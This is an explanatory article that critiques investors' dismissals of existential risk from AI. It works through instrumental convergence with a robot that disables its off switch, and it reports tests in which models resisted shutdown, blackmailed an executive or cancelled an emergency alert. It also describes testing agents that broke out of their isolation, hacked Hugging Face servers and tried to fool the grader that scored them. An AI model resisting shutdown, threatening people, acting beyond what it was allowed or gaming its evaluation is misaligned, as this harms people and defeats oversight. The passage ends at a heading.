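# Venture Investors' and Accelerationists' Dismissals of Existential Risk from AI

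## Who dismisses the risk and what they deny

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Many AI researchers and the heads of several companies that build the most advanced systems take this risk seriously, but some prominent technology investors and executives reject it or play it down. The most outspoken is Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who set out his view in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. People who dismiss the risk often deny different things, even when they sound alike.

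The case for the risk starts with AI companies' attempts to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Nobody has shown that progress must stop at the human level. Developers train such a system rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and they cannot simply read off afterwards what goals it has learned. If those goals differ from what people want, a system that plans, persuades and hacks better than people do may prevail over them. It would not need to be conscious or to hate anyone, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. *Why AI may not save the world*, a forum reply to Andreessen, summarizes the argument by saying that AI will be smarter than all of us combined, that its goals may be unrelated to ours, and that controlling it would then be virtually impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest, predicting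 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Arc magazine discusses, that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. One can take the risk seriously on much weaker grounds, such as the view that even a modest chance of losing everything is too high.

A venture capital firm pools other people's money, invests it in young companies and keeps a share of the gains. Most of the companies return little, so the firm relies on the few that return many times what it put in. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (usually written a16z), works this way, and AI is central to many of the startups it backs.

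An accelerationist holds that people should develop technology, AI above all, as fast as possible. Andreessen endorses accelerationism in the manifesto and defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and treats faster technological growth as a moral or even a physical imperative. Its name is a play on effective altruism (Fortune, 2023), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about AI. Dismissing the risk does not make someone an accelerationist, since a person could think the danger imaginary and not care how fast AI develops. An accelerationist could also believe the danger is real and still want to go ahead.

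### How the dispute became public

Researchers had argued about existential risk from AI for years before most people heard of it. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

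Andreessen answered a week later, on June 6, with *Why AI Will Save the World*. The essay appeared on a16z's website and was nearly 7,000 words long, according to Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. The Free Press, an online publication, also published it as *AI Will Save the World*. Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* highlighted the passage in which he calls the worried a "cult" that has drawn in some actual industry experts, a point he had to concede because such experts had just signed the statement he was answering.

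He explained why he wrote the essay later that month in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He said that technology companies owe the public an explanation of what they do, but that he was prompted to write because the "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and demands for regulation had gone so far that he could not let them continue. The essay was therefore a political intervention from the start, as well as an argument about AI.

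*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on October 16, 2023. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, reported it the same day, under a headline about 50 billion people settling other planets. The manifesto is broader than the June essay, covering markets, energy and growth as well as AI. It mentions existential risk by name only once, at the top of a list that also includes "sustainability" and "tech ethics". Andreessen describes the items on the list as names for a six-decade campaign to demoralize society. By then he had an audience in government. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* noted that he was about to appear at a forum on AI run by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. A month after the manifesto, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Andreessen posted "E/acc!" that Saturday. Fortune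 took the post as confirmation that he saw the dispute as accelerationists against "doomers", the dismissive label for people who think AI may cause catastrophe.

Axios described a third group outside these two camps. These critics, many of them academics, regard both the hopes and the fears as "AI hype" and would rather deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Andreessen disagrees entirely with them about how powerful the technology is.

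### The speakers

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, founded Netscape, and started a16z with Ben Horowitz in 2009. He holds that AI has no will of its own, that fear of it is a moral panic (a wave of public fear out of proportion to the threat), and that slowing it would cost lives and help China. His views have not changed much. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he still describes AI as best understood as code, according to the firm's summary. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation posted in June 2026, he says many of the biggest barriers to progress come from regulation, policy choices and infrastructure, according to its summary.

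Horowitz has taken part in the dispute alongside Andreessen. The two discussed the manifesto on a16z's podcast in October 2023, and the firm reposted the episode in January 2026 as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. The clearest sign of Horowitz's own view is a second-hand account in the New York Review of Books. It reports that Donald Trump told the two men that AI is "very scary" but that America has to win, because otherwise China wins, and that they agreed.

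Martin Casado, a computer scientist, is a general partner at a16z. Ten days after Marc Andreessen's June essay, the firm posted *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation between the two men about why AI "won't destroy the world". The firm's summary credits the argument to Andreessen, so the episode is weak evidence of Casado's own views.

Outside a16z, David Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures and has served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Jensen Huang, an executive rather than a venture investor, runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train their systems. Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal, the data-analysis company Palantir and the venture firm Founders Fund, and has argued for more than a decade that technological progress has largely stalled outside computing.

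Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip startup Extropic, helped start effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Andreessen names that account, @BasedBeffJezos, among the manifesto's "patron saints", along with Adam Smith and Friedrich Nietzsche.

These dismissals don't represent the venture business as a whole. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from the venture firm Point Nine, calls Andreessen a legend but objects that he psychoanalyzes the people who voice concerns and hardly addresses the concern itself. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the June essay, makes nearly the same complaint. He sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but still thinks Andreessen failed to answer the question.

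### Four different claims

Someone who waves the risk away may mean any of these:

- Catastrophe is impossible.
- Catastrophe is possible but very unlikely.
- Catastrophe is less likely, or less bad, than the harm that delay would do.
- Catastrophe is a real possibility, and a price worth paying.

They need different evidence, and an objection that defeats one can leave the others standing.

Calling catastrophe impossible is a claim about what AI is, and Andreessen makes it in the June essay. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", meaning that it ascribes to a machine something only living things can have. In the manifesto he also denies that people will lose control of AI, writing that they "will always be the masters of technology". He does expect AI to be powerful, calling it a "universal problem solver" and predicting an "intelligence takeoff".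 He therefore accepts the first step in the case for the risk, which is about AI's capability, but rejects the step about its goals.

His denial is also narrower than it seems. He discusses five common fears about AI and calls four of them "not actually real". He accepts the remaining one, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, and mentions criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. As Guzman notes, he also thinks people can use AI for defense. That may be true, but a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen does not need a machine with a will, so the category-error argument cannot rule out such a catastrophe.

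The claim that catastrophe is very unlikely is different because it is an estimate, which evidence can change. Andreessen moves toward this claim in the Stratechery interview. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, summarized his view as saying there is no real evidence for the risk, and Andreessen agreed. Thompson then asked whether anything could change his mind. Andreessen said that a system that wakes up and starts to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do" would. His examples, half in jest, were an AI that builds its own chip plants and an AI that hires a hitman to kill him. This answer is hard to reconcile with the charge of a category error. If believing in the risk were a confusion like thinking the number seven could be green, no observation should count as evidence for it. The interview makes more sense if Andreessen regards the danger as an empirical question and is very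 confident of his answer.

Most of the rhetoric compares the risks of AI with the harm of delaying it. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI would have averted, had it not been prevented, a form of murder. Near the end of the June essay, in a line quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he says the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins dominance and the West does not. Horowitz's reported agreement with Trump is another example, and it came in reply to a sentence that began by granting that AI is scary. Thiel's complaint about stagnation broadly supports the same argument, since slowing AI does more harm if few other fields are progressing.

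A person can make this comparison without thinking the risk is small. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% might still oppose a pause because they think it would barely reduce the danger while patients went without new medicines. The comparison requires estimates of how much risk a delay removes and how much harm it does. Andreessen can skip the first estimate because, if catastrophe is impossible, any harm from a delay is enough reason to reject it. A reader who doubts that catastrophe is impossible has to weigh the two independently, since neither essay includes that comparison.

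The last claim accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe but holds that the gains would justify it. This view fits most naturally with effective accelerationism. If growth is an imperative, especially a physical one, the survival of humans in particular may have to come second. Andreessen praises the movement but does not endorse sacrificing humanity. He says he believes in "risk, in leaps into the unknown", but he also insists that the machinery of technology and markets "serves us", and he looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more.

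### The numbers they have given

People in the field often state their estimate as a "p(doom)", the probability of a very bad outcome from AI. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, warns that people define the term differently. Some count only a takeover by AI, others include a plague from an AI-designed weapon or a nuclear war that AI sets off, and many give no time horizon. The figures are therefore hard to compare, but they vary so widely that vague definitions are unlikely to explain all of the difference. According to Arc, Yudkowsky puts the odds at 99.5% and Soares above 95%. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years, and the mean was 14.4%.

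Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, claims that catastrophe is very unlikely and puts a number on it. His estimate, among the lowest, is less than 0.01%, which he considers less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Any probability above zero still leaves the question of what precautions to take. A 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which a government would ordinarily spend something to avoid.

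PauseAI's list has no entry for Andreessen, Horowitz, Casado, Sacks, Huang, Thiel or Verdon. Other compilers list only Andreessen among the seven, at 0%. They cite a March 2024 New Yorker article about the AI safety scene by Andrew Marantz, not anything Andreessen wrote. The figure matches the June essay if "doom" means a machine that decides to kill us. It is harder to reconcile with the interview, where he could say what would alarm him. He gives no figure in either essay for the danger he does accept, which is people using AI to do terrible things.

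## The argument that AI is only math and has no will

Andreessen takes barely two paragraphs of his June 2023 essay to explain why AI cannot turn on people. He starts from biology. Evolution, he writes, "primed" animals and humans over billions of years to fight for survival, and AI has no such history. It is "math – code – computers". It has no wants or goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". Step by step, the argument runs:

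1. Living things have drives because evolution selected for them.
2. AI is math and code running on computers. It is not alive, and it did not evolve.
3. Therefore AI has no goals.
4. Therefore the idea that AI might decide to kill people is a "category error".

In the same passage he says that people build, own, use and control AI. Whether that is true is a separate question from whether AI has goals. People own and mostly control guard dogs, which have goals, and the claim could also be false of an AI that had none.

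Andreessen's conclusion that AI has no goals does not follow from his premises. Birds fly because they evolved wings, but airplanes fly without having evolved. The argument also needs the premise that only evolution can produce goals, or that only living things can have them. Andreessen asserts the second without arguing for it. In its rejoinder, the venture firm Point Nine called this sentence of the essay a strong candidate for any prize for packing the most questionable assumptions into the fewest words.

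### Is it a category mistake?

The English philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the term "category mistake" famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). It means treating a thing as belonging to one logical type when it belongs to another. In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way all of these are organized, but the visitor imagines it as one more building. Ryle also gave "Saturday is in bed" as an example of the nonsense that results from such mistakes.

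Nobody needs to check whether the sentence "Saturday is in bed" is true, and denying it is almost as odd as asserting it. But people understand "AI will decide to kill people" and can describe what they would see if it came true. Its denial, which is Andreessen's own position, also makes sense. The claim may well be false, but showing that requires looking at AI systems.

Ryle's own views also fit poorly with this argument. He introduced the idea to attack Descartes's picture of the mind as a hidden thing inside the body, which he mocked as "the ghost in the machine". In Ryle's account, saying that a woman wants to win an election largely describes what she is disposed to do, such as campaign, raise money and turn down other jobs. It does not report an extra event behind her behavior. Ryle was writing about people, so one can't simply cite him in support of the view that machines have goals.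 But anyone who denies that a machine has goals, however it behaves, because it lacks some inner spark is closer to the view Ryle attacked than to his own.

Andreessen may be using the phrase more loosely, to mean that AI programs are statistical models, that nothing suggests such models will develop aims of their own, and that planning for this would be guarding against a far-fetched danger. That is a reasonable kind of argument, but it is a forecast that could turn out wrong as the programs change.

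### "Only math" and "only chemistry"

A running AI system is a physical process, unlike math in the strict sense, which is abstract and cannot hurt anyone. The system runs on computers that draw power and send messages, and if people connect those computers to the right tools, it can write software, spend money or operate machinery. Andreessen does mention computers, but his reassurance depends on the word "math". If anything in this dispute is what Ryle called a category mistake, it is confusing a machine with the mathematics that describes it.

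The same reasoning would also show that people have no goals. A human brain is only chemistry, with charged particles crossing membranes and molecules drifting over the gaps between cells. No single brain cell has goals, but people do, because a large system can have properties that none of its parts has. Being only math therefore can't show that AI lacks goals. A missile's guidance system is also only math, and it still keeps the missile following an aircraft.

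A defender of Andreessen could cite the philosopher John Searle's point that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, and argue that a simulated mind is likewise not a mind. This may be right about consciousness, though philosophers have not settled the question. But simulating some activities is the same as doing them. A program that simulates adding up a restaurant bill has added it up, and a program that simulates playing chess is playing chess. Planning, persuading and hacking seem to be activities of this kind, and they are the abilities that the case for existential risk depends on.

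The toaster comparison also fails because a toaster does one job, and newer toasters do the same job. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, makes a related argument that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and not at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Alexander (2026) replies that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and political forecasts, often without special training in either, and that each generation improves on the last. He notes that an OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. None of this proves that AI has goals, but it does mean that nobody can infer a limit on what AI will do from the fact that it is a machine. Andreessen is right that AI is a computer program, but it is not "like any other" in what it can do, just as humans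 are animals that can do things other animals cannot.

### What it takes to have a goal

People use the word "goal" to mean either a felt desire, such as thirst, or a system's reliable tendency to steer toward an outcome and correct its course when something gets in the way. AI may never have goals in the first sense, but whether it has them in the second depends on how it behaves.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on the steering kind. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: calculating from its physics, asking what its designer built it for, and taking what he called the intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it wants and believes, and predicting that it will act sensibly on both. No one can predict a strong chess program's next move from the voltages in its chips, but anyone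 who knows the game can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing. Dennett held that where this strategy works reliably and in many circumstances, the system really does have goals, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

His theory gives a sensible result for toasters, because saying that a toaster wants to brown the bread predicts nothing beyond what we already know from its design. If the bread jams, the toaster doesn't look for another way to make toast, whereas a chess program finds an attack on the other side of the board when its opponent blocks the first.

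Searle rejected the theory. He thought machines have only "as-if" goals, and that real goals depend on the biology of brains. Even if he was right, a player can still lose to a program with as-if goals. For judging danger, it is enough that a goal steers the machine's behavior. Searle's objection is relevant to whether AI can suffer or deserve blame.

Such goals could come from training instead of evolution. Developers start with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. The program produces an output, and the training procedure measures how far it falls short as a number called the loss. The procedure then nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. In symbols, each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is a small step size.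 In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks, and the procedure makes the kinds of actions that earned a high score more likely. Over many attempts, this favors whatever inner workings lead to success.

Evolution kept whatever led to surviving offspring, much as training keeps whatever leads to high scores. If selection explains why animals have drives, Andreessen's appeal to biology is a reason to expect that training could give AI systems something comparable. He is right, however, that there is little reason to think AI will acquire hunger, fear or jealousy this way, because training does not select for survival among rivals.

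In his notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs accuses him of a bait and switch. Andreessen first promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate" and offers "the machine version of infinite love". Later, he describes AI as code that wants nothing. Jacobs predicts that readers will never learn how a machine can have every virtue and no vice. He also guesses that Andreessen would say the chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his spouse was only a language model processing text and was not trying to do anything.

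"Compassionate" can fairly describe how a machine treats people without implying that it feels anything, and Andreessen supports the word with a report that medical chatbots show more empathy than doctors. But anyone who uses the word this way has to let others call a system hostile or deceitful because of what it does. Someone who says AI can act with compassion without feeling any cannot consistently add that its lack of feeling prevents it from ever acting against anyone.

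### Why most goals favor staying switched on

This shows only that an AI system could have goals in the sense that matters. Very few people would give one the goal of killing anybody. The worry is that it might harm people while pursuing some other goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers take special care to prevent it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual name, instrumental convergence, which means that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones. Point Nine retells the standard illustration, in which an AI instructed to maximize paperclip production turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips.

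The mechanism is easier to see in a program that plans a delivery robot's day. The program lists possible plans, predicts how many deliveries each would complete, and selects the plan with the highest predicted number. The robot works from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. and makes five deliveries an hour. There is a 50% chance that at noon its operators will send a radio signal that switches it off for the rest of the day.

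If the robot leaves its off switch alone, it makes 20 deliveries before noon and has an even chance of making 20 more, for an expected total of 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30. If it spends the first hour disabling the switch, it works the other seven hours for certain and makes 35 deliveries. The program selects the plan that disables the switch because a robot that is off makes no deliveries. It has no fear of shutdown, and its score contains no term for survival.

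Disabling the switch comes out ahead however many deliveries the robot makes an hour, because it takes one hour and saves, on average, two of the four afternoon hours. The same is true if the robot spends its hours on paperclips or vaccinations, which is why Omohundro and Bostrom expect such different goals to lead to similar behaviour. The choice does depend on the probability of shutdown and the time needed to avoid it. If the chance of shutdown is p and disabling the switch takes c hours, disabling it is worthwhile whenever 4p is greater than c. With the same chance of shutdown, a clumsy robot that needed three hours would leave the switch alone. One that needed an hour would disable it if the chance of shutdown were above 25%, and one that needed only six minutes would do so at anything above 2.5%. A more capable system needs less time, so one that had always accepted shutdown might stop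 accepting it after an upgrade, with no change in its goal.

The designers could deduct 10 points for disabling the switch. That plan would then score 25 and no longer be the best. But they may have overlooked a plan in which the robot waits somewhere without radio reception for half an hour around noon, misses the signal and makes 37.5 deliveries on average. A better remedy is to credit the robot, after a shutdown, with the deliveries it would have made. Leaving the switch alone then scores 40 whether or not the signal comes, which is more than the robot would score by disabling the switch or avoiding the signal.

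| Plan | Score: deliveries only | Score with a 10-point penalty for disabling the switch | Score with credit for deliveries lost to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Disable the switch (one hour) | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| Wait out of radio range at noon (half an hour) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Researchers call the last remedy utility indifference. It works here because the designers know exactly how much a shutdown would lower the program's score, and the program maximizes exactly the score they specified. Neither condition is easy to meet with a large trained model.

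The example applies only to a planner that can predict and act on its off switch, and ordinary route-planning software deals only with routes. The general thesis is also weaker than some of its supporters suggest. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that because resources help with any goal, a very intelligent system will, by default, disempower any other intelligent beings in its way. This conclusion goes much further than its premise. The clumsy robot leaves its switch alone because evasion takes too much effort, and cooperating with people might likewise take a system less effort than fighting them. How far that holds depends on how capable the system is and on what people can do to stop it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI agents resist shutdown.

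### LeCun's better version of the argument

Yann LeCun defends a conclusion close to Andreessen's with a much better argument. He accepts that machines can have goals, and the AI he wants to build would have them, but he denies that intelligence brings with it any wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek power because they descend from social primates, for whom rank meant food and mates. He often points out that orangutans are nearly as clever as we are but live mostly alone and show no interest in ruling anyone. The cleverest people are also not usually the ones who seek high office. In his view, an AI would have a drive to dominate only if its designers put one in, and they have no reason to.

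Both sides accept much of this. In the paper where he named instrumental convergence, Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. Someone who accepts it agrees with LeCun that a highly intelligent machine need not care about power for its own sake. They disagree over whether it would seek power as a means to other goals. The delivery robot disables its switch because of a calculation that involves no drive to dominate, so LeCun's point about primates does not affect the result. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019, using the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

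LeCun answered that this would matter only if people clever enough to build such a machine were foolish enough to give it an objective without safeguards. He has since proposed a design in which a system plans actions to satisfy an objective, subject to guardrails that its builders wire in and it cannot alter. The credit in the delivery example is a safeguard of this general kind, and it works. LeCun's case would be strong if designers could give a machine any objective they liked and be sure it would pursue it, though they would still have to anticipate the plan with the radio dead spot.

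Today's leading models are trained by reward, and the inner workings that earn the reward need not contain the objective the developers had in mind. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Nate Soares, discusses the difference between systems that people have "grown" and systems they have "crafted". It also covers the common analogy with evolution. Natural selection "rewarded" our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced creatures that like sugar and sex and invented diet soda and contraception. The analogy is only suggestive, because developers can watch a model in training, test it and correct it, while evolution had no overseer. Still, it shows that a selection process can consistently reward one thing and produce something with different aims.

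LeCun partly concedes the point. He has long complained that large language models are hard to control, which is one reason he wants a different design. His argument about designers therefore applies to machines he hopes people will build, and it is less reassuring about the ones companies sell now. It also depends on designers being careful, but a government could deliberately design an AI to seek power on its behalf.

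### Ownership and control

Andreessen's remaining claim is that people own and control AI, which would be reassuring even if he were wrong about its goals. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast popular among AI researchers, criticized this claim on June 13, 2023, a week after the essay appeared. He wrote that the idea that you will completely control "any system you build is obviously false," and that "a hacker like Marc should know that". Programmers spend much of their time working out why their code did something they didn't intend. Another of Patel's examples was Chernobyl, whose builders did not want a meltdown.

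Andreessen did not write "completely", so Patel is answering a stronger claim than Andreessen made. But Andreessen needs the stronger claim, because if people mostly but not completely control AI, some danger remains and the question becomes how much danger there is.

Owning a technology does very little to ensure that it is safe. The United States government owned the hydrogen bomb it tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because one form of lithium that they had thought was inert took part in the reaction. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, even though the bomb had no will. An accident like this ends by itself, since a bomb does not respond to attempts to contain it. A system that steers toward a goal may respond, as the delivery robot does when its designers penalize one way of avoiding shutdown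 and leave another open.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a different objection on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He asked the host to imagine trying to keep control of someone who thinks and moves a thousand times faster. Even a willing subordinate would be hard to supervise, because he would wait hours or days for each piece of feedback and meanwhile continue the job as he understood it. He would end up making most of the decisions without any wish to escape. The thousandfold speed is Aguirre's assumption, and an owner could order a fast system to stop and wait for approval, but the system would then lose much of the speed that made it worth buying.

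"Controlled by people" also leaves open which people. In a late 2025 podcast conversation with Horowitz and David Sacks, Andreessen raised the fear that a few companies, governments or "super AIs" might come to own and control everything. He said experience had more or less answered it, since AI had some 600 million users and was proving "hyperdemocratizing". Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, a newsletter piece from that November, objects that having many users is no protection. People who rely on an AI for advice, lessons and company give whoever controls it a way to influence them, and the more useful it is, the more they will rely on it. This reasoning is sound, whatever one thinks of the danger. It is also striking that Andreessen answered the part about super AIs with a count of users, when he could have repeated his 2023 argument, according to which a program cannot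 own or control anything.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Andreessen has not withdrawn the argument. In January 2026 his firm reposted Andreessen and Casado's discussion of the original essay and, in the description, called fears of existential catastrophe misplaced.

Other executives now tend to argue differently. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030 (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). He called predictions of extinction within a few years irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Someone who fears a catastrophe in 2040 could accept Huang's claim, since it only covers the years up to 2030. But a probability of zero is hard to justify. If AI could not have goals, that would help justify it,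 but not fully, because people could still use AI to kill. Without that argument, Huang needs evidence about what AI systems will be able to do by 2030 and how well people will control them, and such evidence could support a very low probability but hardly zero.

The following month, the technology entrepreneur Stephen Messer came closer to the original argument. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) describes the fear as one of machines "waking up" and of "digital consciousness escaping the lab", the same idea as Andreessen's toaster coming alive. But the delivery robot disables its switch without waking up. Most of Messer's article concerns jobs and the motives of the people giving the warnings. On extinction, he says that AI will not end humanity this year or next, and adds, "Not unless we decide we want it." This is the most hopeful form of Andreessen's claim about control. Messer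 treats humanity as a single "we" that makes one decision, but companies and governments each decide what to build and how much to let it do. All of them could want humanity to survive and still together build something that none of them can stop.

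## What tests and incidents with AI agents show about goals

Andreessen says AI has no goals. If he is right, an AI system should never work against the people who run it, except by malfunctioning. Researchers can check this by watching AI agents, systems that use software tools to pursue a task through many steps with little supervision, and several groups have done so in invented settings. In an unplanned incident in 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers.

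### Tests in invented settings

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research tested AI models with a choice much like the delivery robot's. Its researchers gave the models a series of simple math problems to solve on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs, while the Claude and Gemini models complied.

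Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that o3 had simply received two conflicting orders. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the interference stopped. The conflicting orders probably explain much of the result but not all of it. In a fuller paper that September, Palisade reported that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered even when instructed not to.

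Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) covered 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model handled email for an invented company and had an assigned goal, such as promoting American industry. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model tried to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

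Anthropic then removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, and the blackmail stopped. Random malfunction would not follow that pattern. In an even more artificial scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room where he would die without help, and most of the models cancelled the emergency alert in at least some runs.

### Contrived stories and signing apes

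The details of the blackmail story point toward blackmail. Real inboxes rarely contain both a threat and the means of defeating it, and Anthropic deliberately left the models few other options. The models have also learned from vast amounts of human writing, including many stories in which a machine fights back against people who want to switch it off, so they may just have continued the story in the obvious way.

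One of Anthropic's own results suggests that Claude Opus 4 was not just giving testers the drama they seemed to want. In a variant where the model first considered whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behavior.

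*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Some of the ape researchers reported that chimpanzees were forming sentences in sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had led one such project, later studied the videotapes and concluded that his chimpanzee, Nim, was mostly copying his teachers' signs. The paper argues that the ape researchers credited their subjects with human traits, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. It urges AI researchers to avoid these faults.

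Anthropic's study reports rates and includes control conditions, so the criticism that the evidence is anecdotal mostly doesn't apply to it. The criticism that researchers read too much into what models write is stronger. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes passages in which Anthropic wrote that models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" and credited them with "deliberate strategic reasoning". Those phrases interpret text that the models produced, and the reported rates would be the same without them.

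A company whose AI agent sends a blackmail threat has a problem even if the agent is only imitating a novel. But if agents misbehave only in scenarios staged to resemble fiction, companies can mostly avoid the problem. Anthropic itself wrote in 2025 that it knew of no such misbehavior in real-world use. Evidence from settings that nobody designed to provoke bad behavior is therefore much more informative, and such evidence appeared the following summer.

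### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill on ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

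Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to succeed, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

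The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. In its technical report, OpenAI confirms that agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine, gained access to passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on July 19. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

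Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. OpenAI later locked away the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, paused some training and called the incident a "warning shot". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent and that he found it "mind-blowing" that everything had happened autonomously, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Reports ‘Unprecedented’ Autonomous Hack by AI Agents*.

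The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the flags were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

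### Whether the agents were following instructions

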